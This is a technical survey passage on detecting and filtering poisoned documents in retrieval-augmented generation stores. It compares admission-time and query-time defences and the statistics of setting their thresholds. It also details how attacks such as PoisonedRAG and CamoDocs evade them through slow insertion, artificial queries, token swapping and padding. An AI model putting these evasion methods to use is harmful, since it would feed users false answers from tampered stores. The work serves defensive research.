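Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

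Suppose a defender sorts batches into three kinds according to how similar their documents are, and this is all the defender can observe.

| Kind of batch | Share of legitimate batches | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 10% | 20% |
| Fairly similar | 30% | 40% |
| Loosely related | 60% | 40% |

The first two kinds together make up 60% of attacks and 40% of legitimate batches, so a test that flags these two kinds has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. No other test achieves a larger difference between the two rates, so the total variation distance is 0.20.

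At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit allows a recall of at most 21%, but the best achievable recall here is 2%. Very similar batches are only twice as common among attacks as among legitimate uploads, so a test that selects a random tenth of them flags 1% of legitimate batches and 2% of attacks. If the attacker adjusts the documents until both columns match, the distance is zero and every test flags the same share of attacks as of legitimate batches.

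For any test, "the test flags this batch" is an event. Its probability is the recall among attacks and the false-positive rate among legitimate batches. An event's probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, so the recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most that distance.

The paper proves the limit for tests that use only the embeddings of the new documents and the sentinels, but its abstract extends the conclusion to every ingestion-time filter. At admission, a defender also has the text, the source and the documents already in the store. For example, a text check could flag ten new documents that all give one arbitrary code as the correct answer, although an attacker with a plausible claim could word it differently in each.

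### What a failed classifier can show

The limit matters only if the distance is small. To test whether it is, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier that combines many small decision trees. They gave it thousands of batches, describing each by its documents' similarities to one another, their hub rates, the sentinels they share, the shape of the group and its distance from the sentinels. They compared the attacks with legitimate uploads in the same kind of location. The classifier did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46, and they took this as evidence that the distance is close to zero.

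But a classifier can only show that the distance is at least a certain size. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) sets out the relation. If a classifier has an error rate e on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate batches, then

TV ≥ 1 − 2e

The two sides are equal only for the best possible classifier. An error rate of 48% shows that the distance is at least 0.04, but the distance could be as high as 0.90 if the best possible classifier had an error rate of 5%. The statistical methods that Michel and Näf (2020) developed from such classifiers in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* also give only a minimum.

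Testing more batches would not solve the problem. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) prove that samples alone can't provide a useful upper bound on the total variation distance between continuous distributions. Samples from such distributions never contain the same value twice, so the data can't rule out that the distributions are completely separate. Any method that guarantees a correct upper bound with 95% confidence for all distributions must therefore return 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time, even if the distributions are identical and the samples are very large.

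A defender can make assumptions about the distributions or ask a less demanding question. Hore and Barber propose adding the same random noise to both samples and measuring the distance between the blurred distributions, because they can calculate a valid upper bound on that distance. But blurring can hide fine differences, and the method may need a lot of data in high dimensions.

The classifier failed even though it had more information than the two group statistics, so simple combinations of the usual measurements probably won't separate these attacks from these uploads. Some other measurement might still separate them.

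### How common matched uploads are

The result also depends on which legitimate uploads the defender has to let through. The same kind of classifier perfectly separated attacks from legitimate uploads in their natural locations (AUROC 1.00), including uploads on tightly focused topics and on niche topics that the sentinels barely cover. The AUROC fell to 0.46 only when the legitimate uploads were real documents whose vectors Pathak and Sharma had moved to locations where the gate would admit an attack.

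They argue that this is the fair comparison, since an honest person could upload documents on a subject that no sentinel covers. Without this comparison, the classifier may only be learning that the attack lies in an unusual place. The concern is reasonable, but the moved vectors only show what such an upload might look like, not how often one occurs.

The frequency determines how well a defence can work. In a mixed test with a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads. If it flagged almost none of the others, matched uploads must have made up about a quarter of the legitimate ones, since 0.01/0.038 = 0.26. Suppose that matched uploads are indistinguishable from attacks and all other uploads are easy to tell apart. The best recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is then 0.01 divided by the share of matched uploads:

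| Matched uploads among legitimate ones | Best recall |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

Under the same assumptions, the distance between attacks and the whole mixture in the test is about 0.74. A defender who flagged everything in the matched locations would catch all the attacks along with 26% of legitimate uploads. That is too many false alarms for most stores, but it is far better than flagging at random.

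The true share probably varies a lot between stores. An archive of tax law may go months without a new subject. Many may appear in a medical database at the start of a pandemic, or in the document store of a company that launches products every week. A defender can estimate the share by running the classifier on past uploads and counting how many it confuses with simulated attacks.

The perfect score against natural uploads may also overstate how well the classifier would detect a real attack. The attackers chose the width of the cone to pass the two group statistics. They didn't try to imitate the locations of ordinary uploads, which an attacker who knew about the classifier would do.

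A simpler argument supports Pathak and Sharma's conclusion for subjects the store hardly covers. An attacker can take ten genuine articles on such a subject and change one fact in each. The embeddings should hardly change, as with the altered episode count earlier, so the batch looks almost exactly like an honest upload of the originals. The articles also fill most of the top 10 because the store has few others on the subject. On a well-covered subject, the altered articles would have to outrank good documents already in the store. The attacker may then need to move their embeddings unusually close to the question's, which could leave a trace, but the experiments don't settle whether a defender could find it.

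### From ideal vectors to text

The group tests in the main experiments used ideal vectors. When Pathak and Sharma replaced these with HotFlip text, the average similarity to the target question fell from about 0.98 to 0.77, so the margin above the typical bar shrank from 0.30 to 0.09.

The token version was weaker, but its ten documents still took 9.2 places on average, and 7.0 of those places went to documents that also escaped detection. The classifier again failed to distinguish them from matched uploads. Lower similarity to the question allows the documents to be further apart from each other, so it doesn't necessarily make the group easier to detect. By the formula given for CamoDocs, the minimum average similarity between ten documents falls from 0.96 to 0.55.

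These token sequences are garbled, and a perplexity filter catches them. The plain-prose documents avoid that filter, but their reported results cover only the single-document gate, so the 88% success rate and the 4.5 remaining places come from two different versions of the attack. Ten documents that repeat the same question and claim probably have very similar embeddings, so the first group statistic might catch them. To avoid this, the attacker would have to vary the wording while keeping every document close to the question. A stronger demonstration would use fluent documents that pass the group tests and then measure the model's answers.

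As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the paper or a reply to it. The closest independent work, *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026), studies a different attack, which spreads support for one false answer over five documents. Each document is a paragraph of about 120 words, of which 19 to 29 support the false answer. For example, one document presents the false answer as background, and another blurs the difference between the true and false answers.

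They tested 108 combinations of collection, search method, number of results, databases and language model. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack's success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points, and poisoning both of two databases instead of one raised it by 11. This supports the general idea that individually weak documents can be effective in combination. A scoring system that Pereira and colleagues designed also rated most of the text as normal. But that system checks for explicit claims, instructions and repeated keywords, so the experiment doesn't show whether the documents could be detected from their embeddings.

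Other defences have yet to be tested on such groups. *RAGuard* (2026) removes a retrieved document if the answer changes a lot without it. If several documents support the same false answer, removing any one of them changes little. The paper calls this its central known weakness and leaves measuring it to future work.

### Using demand

Pathak and Sharma propose waiting for users' queries to provide the missing evidence. When a query retrieves its top 10 results, their detector measures recency, the share of those results that entered the store within a recent period. It also counts how many different queries retrieve the same group of new documents.

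Many different queries retrieve legitimate documents on a new topic, so the detector flags new documents as suspicious when they dominate the results for one query and hardly any other query retrieves them.

The test included attacks on 300 questions and 300 legitimate uploads on new topics. The detector caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it flagged none of the 714 ordinary queries that retrieved the legitimate new documents. The classifier at admission had a recall of only 4.2%, so the comparison supports the claim that demand contains information the embeddings lack.

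The test used a fixed snapshot of the store and its queries. In a live system, the first query to retrieve a new group of documents provides the same evidence whether the group is legitimate or planted, because no other query has retrieved it yet. The detector can flag the group immediately and risk rejecting a useful new topic, or wait and risk letting users receive false answers. The experiment didn't measure how many answers an attacker could change during that wait.

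Low demand can also be normal. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures* (2023) notes that most retrieval systems return some documents far more readily than others. A new set of articles about a rare fault may answer only one question, which may be asked by one customer a month. Such articles would look much like the attack, unlike uploads on topics that many people ask about.

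Pathak and Sharma describe four ways around the detector. An attacker could:

- **Target a popular question** and settle for some of the places. Many real queries would then retrieve the planted documents, so the group would no longer seem to lack demand.
- **Spread the documents over several popular questions**, so that no group appears for only one of them.
- **Add the documents slowly.** If the detector treats the last 30 days as recent and requires six recent documents in the top 10, an attacker who adds one a week never has more than five.
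- **Send artificial queries** that retrieve the documents and make them look useful.

Slow insertion may be the easiest of these, because the attacker only has to wait. The defender can lengthen the period during which a document counts as new, but that period then includes more legitimate documents. Artificial queries are also easy to send to a public chatbot. Requiring accounts or limiting queries per user would make this harder, but the defender would then depend on identifying users as well as documents.

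Some demand is available before admission, however. Embeddings don't show which queries a new document will attract, but a system that keeps a log knows what people have already asked. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses such a log to protect the memory of AI agents. When a new entry arrives, the program compares its embedding with those of recent queries:

score = ½ × highest similarity + ½ × average similarity

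It rejects the entry if the score is far above the average for trusted entries. If someone has recently asked the target question, a document from the narrow cone would have a maximum similarity of about 0.98. An attacker who lowers that similarity by moving the vector away from the question also lowers the document's rank.

This doesn't remove the limit on admission tests. Gowda can guarantee detection only when the poisoned entry is closer to the question than every trusted entry by a sufficient margin. The target question must also be typical of the log, so rare questions and those nobody has asked yet remain exposed. In Gowda's tests, replacing words with synonyms evaded the detector with almost no loss in retrieval. A good new answer to a common question can also score high, so the method is riskier for a help centre, where most documents answer such questions.

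## Scoring the retrieved set when a query arrives

Coordinated documents can avoid being compared when they are added to the database, but they have to appear together in the results for the target question, so a query-time filter receives them as a group. The filters in this section need only the question, the retrieved documents and a few settings fixed in advance. Unlike the demand-based detector, they don't need a record of other queries.

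### Comparing each document with the question

Xian and colleagues found that, with Contriever, a document that copies the question is usually more similar to it than a genuine answer is. A filter by Cheng and colleagues tests for this. It is called RAGuard, but it is a different system from the RAGuard mentioned earlier, which removes a document if the answer changes without it. The defender records how similar clean documents are to the questions that retrieve them, and the filter removes any document whose similarity is extreme by comparison.

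This similarity comes from the embeddings. RAGuard also checks the text by cutting each document in half and comparing how predictable the two halves are to a language model. A large difference can reveal a document assembled from unlike parts. The filter has four cutoffs in all, and 2.5% of clean documents lie beyond each one, so it should remove at most 10% of clean documents.

Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard and found that it removed 9.8% of clean documents on average across four collections. It missed none of the PoisonedRAG documents in the medical collection, 7.8% in the legal one, 14.6% in the financial one and 19.1% on Natural Questions. The test doesn't show how well the similarity signal works without the text signal. All the PoisonedRAG documents in the test contained the target question, and RAGuard misses far more on Natural Questions when the attacker leaves the question out.

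### Comparing the documents with one another

TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG look for retrieved documents that are unusually similar to each other. An attacker who wants several documents in the results typically writes several versions of one claim. Honest documents on the same subject usually come from different writers and cover different parts of it.

The first stage of TrustRAG divides the retrieved documents into two groups with k-means, which picks two centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG then removes documents that are too similar to others in their group, using fixed thresholds of 0.88 for the cosine similarity of their embeddings and 0.25 for the overlap of their wording. A later stage compares the remaining documents with what the language model learned in training.

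RAGDefender first estimates how many documents are poisoned from the sizes of the clusters the retrieved documents form and the distinctive words they share. It then removes that many documents, starting with those that lie closest to the others.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, propose a filter that uses embeddings alone and sets a new threshold for each question:

1. Retrieve ten documents instead of five.
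2. If two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, drop the lower-ranked one.
3. Measure the distance from each remaining document to its nearest neighbour, and sort these distances. The threshold is the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive values.
4. Merge the closest documents into clusters, and stop when the average distance between the two closest clusters exceeds the threshold.
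5. Among clusters of at least three documents, remove the one with the highest suspicion score.

For a cluster of n documents with centre μ and a question with embedding q, the score is

suspicion = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) / σ

where σ is the average distance from the documents to their centre. Five documents with σ = 0.25 and a centre at a cosine of 0.9 to the question score about 6.5. Three documents twice as far from their centre, with the same cosine, score 2.5.

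If the threshold is above 0.702, GuardRAG forms no clusters and keeps every retrieved document. Jiao and colleagues set this cap at 80% of the average distance between documents retrieved for 300 clean questions.

| Filter | Signals from embeddings | Signals from text | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Similarity to the question | Predictability of each half | Every document beyond a cutoff |
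| TrustRAG, first stage | Similarity within two k-means groups | Word overlap | Documents that are too alike |
| RAGDefender | Cluster sizes, closeness to other documents | Shared distinctive words | An estimated number of documents |
| GuardRAG | Near-duplicates, clusters, similarity to the question | None | Near-duplicates and one cluster |

### Ten documents for one question

One of Jiao and colleagues' examples asks what title the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in a football history federation's 1992 vote. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". Five of the ten retrieved documents are poisoned and give "World's Best Defender" in slightly different wording. Of the other five, one gives the correct answer, one confirms who the father is, and three are irrelevant.

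The sorted distances to the nearest neighbour are

0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362, 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951

The first five belong to the poisoned documents. A distance of 0.319 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95, so these documents are near-copies but not similar enough to trigger the duplicate rule. The largest gap is between 0.362 and 0.611, which puts the threshold at 0.486. The five poisoned documents merge into one cluster and the other five stay separate. GuardRAG removes the cluster, and the model answers correctly from the rest.

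The other two clustering filters, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, should also do well here. K-means would probably put the near-copies in one group, and TrustRAG would remove that group if its own encoder also gave them an average similarity above 0.88. RAGDefender would need to estimate N as five, since an estimate of three would leave two false documents in the context.

### How often poisoned documents lie close together

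Jiao and colleagues tested the premise on 900 sets of results, from three attacks on 100 questions in each of three collections. In 896 of them, the poisoned documents were closer to one another on average than to the benign ones. In 862, all the retrieved poisoned documents fell into a single cluster.

The average distance between poisoned documents ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, depending on the attack and the collection, while benign documents averaged 0.65 to 0.68 apart. POISONCRAFT, which builds its documents from a fixed template, produced the smallest distances. A version of PoisonedRAG that also swaps tokens to improve retrieval produced the largest, and all four exceptions came from this version on MS MARCO.

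This is strong evidence about attackers who write five versions of one claim without trying to vary them, but weaker evidence about attackers who know that a defender will look for clusters. A few benign documents may also be much closer to one another than the rest without the averages showing it, and a cluster of three is enough for GuardRAG to act.

### Attack success and answer accuracy

The next table shows results with five PoisonedRAG documents per question and ten retrieved documents. Attack success is the percentage of replies that contain the attacker's answer, and accuracy is the percentage that contain the correct one.

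| Collection | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GuardRAG | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 30 | 8 | 73 | 84 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-2-13B | 77 | 6 | 30 | 88 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 40 | 0 | 63 | 86 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-13B | 80 | 2 | 27 | 86 |
| MS MARCO | GPT-4o | 23 | 2 | 70 | 88 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-13B | 87 | 8 | 23 | 80 |

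Removing the cluster provides most of the protection, but much of the accuracy comes from retrieving more documents. Jiao and colleagues measured the two effects separately on HotpotQA with three poisoned documents and Llama-2-13B. Clustering the usual five documents cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but accuracy reached only 60% because few useful documents remained. Retrieving ten documents before clustering raised accuracy to 86%. Retrieving ten without filtering them lowered attack success only to 74%.

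The weakest result was against the token-swapping version of PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO, where the attack still succeeded for 16.2% of questions on average over six models. In both MS MARCO tests with PoisonedRAG, the poisoned documents were closer to the benign ones than the benign ones were to each other, which makes the two groups harder to separate cleanly.

Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with three other defences, and it had the lowest attack success in almost every case. The three didn't include TrustRAG or RAGDefender, the most similar methods, so the comparison doesn't show that GuardRAG's adaptive clustering is better than theirs. They also tested GuardRAG with fixed thresholds in place of adaptive clustering. On HotpotQA, a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 89% of poisoned documents and 12% of benign ones, while adaptive clustering removed 100% and 3%.

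### When poisoned documents form the majority

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage and for RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's documents for 100 Natural Questions queries. They tested each filter on five poisoned and five clean documents, and then on the five of these ten that Contriever ranked highest, which is what the filters would normally receive.

| Filter | Documents filtered | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Poisoned left per question |
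|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Balanced ten | 99.6% | 12.2% | 0.02 |
| TrustRAG | Top five | 99.0% | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| RAGDefender | Balanced ten | 88.4% | 5.2% | 0.58 |
| RAGDefender | Top five | 71.4% | 23.8% | 1.37 |

TrustRAG's two rows represent very different results for users, although their scores look almost equally good. All five top documents were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no documents for 84. K-means has to form two groups even when all the documents are near-copies, so the documents within each group can be so similar that TrustRAG discards both groups. The problem doesn't show in the clean removal rate because the top-five sets contained only about 21 clean documents in total.

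An empty context prevents the false answer, but the model must then answer from its training data or give no answer, which is a poor result when the correct answer is in a company's private files. An attacker who only wants to suppress a correct answer could do so by planting five copies of almost any relevant text.

RAGDefender usually keeps at least one document, even when all of the top five are poisoned. A filter that removes outliers may discard the honest documents, because they may be the unusual ones. When Jung and colleagues used an isolation forest to remove the two most unusual of the top five documents, PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 61.6% of HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

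GuardRAG relies on retrieving more documents than the attacker has planted. This works with five poisoned documents among ten, the most it was tested with. But an attacker can plant ten, and in Pathak and Sharma's experiments with ideal vectors, ten planted documents took nearly all ten places in the retrieved set. GuardRAG would remove everything if these documents formed one cluster, but if they formed two, it would remove one cluster and pass the other to the model.

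### One poisoned document

GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three documents, so it lets one or two poisoned documents through unless they are grouped with benign ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes unreliable when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five single-document attacks against the full TrustRAG system, including its check against the model's own knowledge. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, averaged over six models. It also includes RobustRAG, which gets answers from separate groups of documents and combines the answers by voting.

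| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, TrustRAG | Success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (one document) | 55% | 49% | 15% |
| AuthChain | 69% | 42% | 16% |
| Direct injection | 72% | 61% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG | 75% | 61% | 15% |
| DenialRAG | 78% | 42% | 14% |

TrustRAG had little effect on a document that only asserts the false answer. It did much better against DenialRAG, which names the correct answer and explains it away. The knowledge check probably accounts for the difference, since an open denial of the correct answer is easier to recognise as a conflict. Clustering can't account for it, because there was only one poisoned document. Even so, DenialRAG succeeded for 53% of questions on Mistral-7B and 36% on GPT-5.2.

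RobustRAG did better because four unpoisoned documents can outvote one poisoned one. With five poisoned documents among ten, it lost most of this advantage. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded for 62 to 76% of questions despite RobustRAG. Unlike clustering, which needs several poisoned documents, voting therefore works best when there are few.

Jung and colleagues show that adding more malicious documents can make an attack less effective. Against TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B, one CorruptRAG document per question succeeded on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions. Ten per question succeeded on 8.3%, because the attack's fixed template made the documents cluster. A clustering defense can therefore force an attacker to use fewer documents or vary them more.

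### Poisoned documents that lie further apart

CamoDocs takes the second option by replacing tokens so that its documents spread out. The table shows its success rate against TrustRAG as a range across three language models.

| Collection | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.9–8.4% | 23.4–29.1% |
| Natural Questions | 6.1–7.3% | 9.1–11.2% |
| MS MARCO | 12.4–13.8% | 15.6–20.5% |

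Spreading the documents apart roughly tripled the success rate on HotpotQA but added only a few percentage points on the other two collections. In a step-by-step test on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, documents with every feature except token replacement succeeded for 11.5% of questions. Replacing tokens to spread the documents apart raised this to 28.7%.

Much of TrustRAG's remaining protection may not come from clustering. Jung and colleagues replaced k-means with DBSCAN, which forms clusters only where documents are dense. DBSCAN classified at least 94.8% of retrieved documents as isolated, and the filter removed none. CamoDocs then succeeded for 37 to 39% of questions, compared with 29.1% under k-means. The attack had succeeded for about 75% of questions against a different filter, which looks for the question in the text and barely affects CamoDocs. TrustRAG's later knowledge check is the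 most likely reason for the difference between 75% and 39%.

Padding can also hide the similarity. When Kumar and Sahaym padded medical documents with shuffled words, the miss rate of their version of TrustRAG's first stage rose from zero to 82.7%. RAGDefender missed fewer of the padded documents (15.1%) but flagged 36.4% of the legitimate ones.

Jiao and colleagues tested two attacks designed to break up the cluster that GuardRAG removes. One divided five poisoned documents into a group of three and a group of two with different content. GuardRAG reduced attack success from 76% to 6% and removed 99% of the poisoned documents. But it removes only one cluster, so it should have left the pair behind if the two groups had been separate. The groups probably still formed a single cluster in nearly every case, so the result probably doesn't show how well GuardRAG handles poisoned documents that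 form two clusters.

In the other, stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidates per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were still retrievable but less concentrated. GuardRAG removed 72% of the chosen documents. Attack success fell from 77% to 23%, and accuracy was 64%. GuardRAG prevented most of the false answers, but far fewer than in the main tests, which Jiao and colleagues accept as a limitation. They did not test CamoDocs, whose documents have an average cosine similarity of 0.84 in TrustRAG's encoder (a distance of about 0.57). GuardRAG could still cluster documents at that distance if the benign ones were clearly further apart.

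### Honest documents that look alike

Five newspapers reporting the same announcement also produce similar documents. GuardRAG has no minimum suspicion score, so whenever its threshold produces a cluster of three or more, it removes one, even if nobody has attacked the store. On unmodified clean results, it removed 11.4% of documents and the model answered 90% of questions correctly.

Jiao and colleagues then added similar benign documents to the results. Near-identical copies did not lower accuracy, because the duplicate rule removed most of the extra copies. Paraphrases were different enough to pass that rule but similar enough to cluster. With paraphrases, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.56 documents per question, and accuracy fell to 72%.

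The same thing can happen during an attack. When asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, GuardRAG retrieved five documents with the false answer, four with the correct one, and an apartment listing. All nine documents about the town's location formed one cluster, so the filter removed them and kept the apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its own knowledge, so checking only the final answer would not have revealed that the filter had removed every document supporting it.

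Jung and colleagues measured this loss for TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model can't know from training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The model scored 3.28% with no documents. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 12.78% of documents, and accuracy fell from 49.10% to 43.70%. The model could answer 37.20% of those questions without documents, so the drop in accuracy on HotpotQA also shows only part of the harm from removing them.

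With a looser similarity threshold of 0.99, TrustRAG still removed 63.87% of the NeoQA documents, and accuracy was 12.62%. Different news articles rarely have an average similarity that high, so the word-overlap test or the later knowledge check was probably removing many of them. But the first stage can remove many legitimate documents even without the knowledge check. In Kumar and Sahaym's version, it removed 66.5% of them in the financial collection, though only 1.4% in the medical one.

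GuardRAG's duplicate rule, its cap on the threshold and its wider retrieval all reduce such losses, but they don't distinguish honest agreement from coordination. Jiao and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The duplicate rule also creates a risk, because it keeps whichever copy ranks higher. If an attacker changes one fact in a genuine article and adds the question at the top, the altered copy may outrank the original. GuardRAG will then delete the original if the two are still similar enough to count as duplicates.

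## Setting the threshold and testing a detection claim

A trust score's usefulness depends on how rare poisoned documents are. Suppose a store holds one million documents, 50 of them poisoned, and a score has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The score flags 45 poisoned documents and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only one in 223 flagged documents is poisoned.

### Base rates and alert budgets

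Let π be the share of documents that are poisoned (the base rate), R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to the same store at three false-positive rates. The last column assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes per document.

| False-positive rate | Legitimate documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Precision | Review time |
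|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 45 | 0.45% | 837 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4.3% | 87 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 12 hours |

The table keeps recall at 90%, which is somewhat optimistic because recall normally falls as the threshold gets stricter. The false-positive rate still matters far more than recall here. In the first row, raising recall to 100% would add only five correct flags, compared with 10,000 wrong ones.

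A defender can instead set an alert budget, which is the number of documents to review. Habler and colleagues found nine of ten planted hubs with a budget of 0.2%, which was only ten documents in their image collections but would be 2,000 in a store of one million.

Precision also depends on how rare the planted documents are. In those collections, one item in 500 was a planted hub. If only 50 documents in a million are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 2,000 can find at most 50, so at least 97.5% of the documents reviewed will be legitimate.

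At query time, the base rate is the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned. Half of the results may be poisoned for a question under attack, but the filter also runs on every other question. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day with ten documents each, and ten of those questions retrieve five poisoned documents each. With the first example's recall and false-positive rate, the filter removes 45 poisoned documents a day and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Removing a legitimate document at this stage usually does less harm than rejecting it at an admission gate, because the model still has the other retrieved documents and the removed one stays in the store.

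### Calibrating on clean documents

Defenders usually set a threshold by scoring clean documents and picking the value that only a chosen share of them exceed. For a false-positive rate of 1% and 10,000 clean documents, this is roughly the 100th highest score. These documents must be held out, meaning the defender didn't use them to build the score. They should also be similar in subject, source and length to the documents the defender will score later. The defender should hold out either all the chunks of an article or none of them, because held-out chunks are in effect not new if the score was built from other chunks of the same article.

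Small calibration sets give unreliable thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym tested several thresholds based on at most 200 clean documents. With 200 documents, the 99th percentile is the second-highest score. If those documents are a random sample, the actual false-positive rate at that score averages 1%, but it falls outside the range from 0.2% to 2.4% in one sample out of ten. In a store of one million documents, that range means about 2,000 to 24,000 false flags. With 10,000 calibration documents, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

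Two hundred documents are too few to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even a threshold at the highest of their scores would flag about 0.5% of new documents on average.

If a score flags none of 200 clean documents, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A report of "no false positives" from a test of that size is compatible with 15,000 false flags in a store of one million clean documents.

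Besides sampling error, a threshold can miss its target false positive rate because new documents may differ from the calibration set. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity threshold meant to flag 1% of clean documents flagged 0.3%, while the DRS threshold flagged about ten times its target. A defender should keep measuring the false positive rate after deployment, which requires checking a sample of the flags by hand.

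### Blocking, quarantine and review

A system can block a flagged document from the results, quarantine it until more evidence arrives (such as confirmation of its source), or send it to a person who decides what to do with it. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Kumar and Sahaym use a rule that they credit to Elkan's work on cost-sensitive learning. Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned. Admitting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. If a miss costs ρ times as much as a false block, blocking is cheaper when

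p > 1/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

In the store of one million, a flagged document has a 0.45% chance of being poisoned at a false-positive rate of 1%. Blocking every flagged document would be justified only if missing a poisoned document did more than 222 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio falls to 22. The harm ratio might exceed 222 for a store of drug dosages, but it probably wouldn't for a collection of product manuals.

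Reviewing a document takes effort whether or not it is poisoned. Suppose a false block has a loss of 1, a miss 20, and a review 0.2, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that a document is poisoned, admitting it minimizes expected loss when p is below 1%, reviewing it does so between 1% and 80%, and blocking it does so above 80%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged document has only a 0.45% chance of being poisoned, so reviewing the flags isn't worthwhile. Review becomes worthwhile at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the chance is 4.3%.

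The calculation for quarantine is the same, with the harm from the delay added to the effort of the later check. A one-day delay hardly matters for an archived contract, but it can make a notice about a service outage useless. Using the average harm of a false block can also be misleading. The earlier test on natural hubs showed that a gate based on hub rate mostly flags the pages that answer the most questions, so its false blocks do more harm than average.

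All of this requires a p that is correct for the store. A detector's output often isn't, because its training data contained a far larger share of poisoned documents. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their classifier on documents of which 34.3% were poisoned. If it gives a document a 99% chance of being poisoned, the odds are 99 to 1, up from 0.52 to 1 before classification, so the evidence multiplied the odds by about 190. In a store where only 50 in a million documents are poisoned, the same evidence gives odds of 190 × 0.00005, or a probability of just under 1%.

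This correction assumes that the original 99% was accurate. When Kumar and Sahaym corrected for the base rate, the total cost of errors didn't fall on medical or financial text, and it rose on legal text.

### Two checks on a test set

The 90% recall used in these calculations has to come from a test, which can be much easier than a real attack. Kumar and Sahaym propose two checks in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026). Both checks require only the poisoned documents, their target questions and the clean collection, so anyone can run them before testing a detector.

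Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection. If containment is high or overlap is low, a detector can easily recognise poisoned documents from the copied question or the unusual length alone.

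| Test set (PoisonedRAG attack) | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, question removed | 0% | 100% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% |
| Medical | 100% | 0% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% |

The legal figure needs careful interpretation because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into passages of exactly 150 words, so any document of another length falls outside the normal range.

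To show how well these cues work alone, they built two detectors that each use only one. The detector that counts words separated the poisoned medical documents from the clean ones without error. The detector that looks for the question in each document caught every poisoned document on Natural Questions and flagged 2.5% of the clean ones. Near-perfect results for a new trust score on either test set are therefore weak evidence that the score uses anything more sophisticated than these cues.

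These cues can also affect scores that never read the text, because they can change a document's embedding.

### What 21 evaluations reported

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, using the papers and the released code and documents. Eight verifiably used poisoned documents that contain the target question. In another five, the poisoned documents had a different cue, such as an unusual length or a false passage repeated up to ten times. Two used documents without the question, and the published material was not enough to classify the other six.

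In one of the five with a different cue, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had roughly 119 to 162. Word count alone separated poisoned from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use, so readers cannot repeat the base-rate calculation for these defences from the published results, however high their recall. Three evaluations reported results with the question removed, but they gave only attack success, not how many legitimate documents the filter discarded.

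The released PoisonedRAG code copies the question into its documents, and a real attacker may well run that code, so catching such documents is useful. But the survey casts doubt on whether a defence that catches them would also catch documents written in another way.

### Deleting the question

The study's clearest experiment compares the two versions of PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages described earlier, which differ only in whether they open with the question. The store retrieved 99% of the passages for their target questions when the opening question was included, and still retrieved 93% when it was removed.

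| Detector | AUROC with question | AUROC without | Miss rate with question | Miss rate without |
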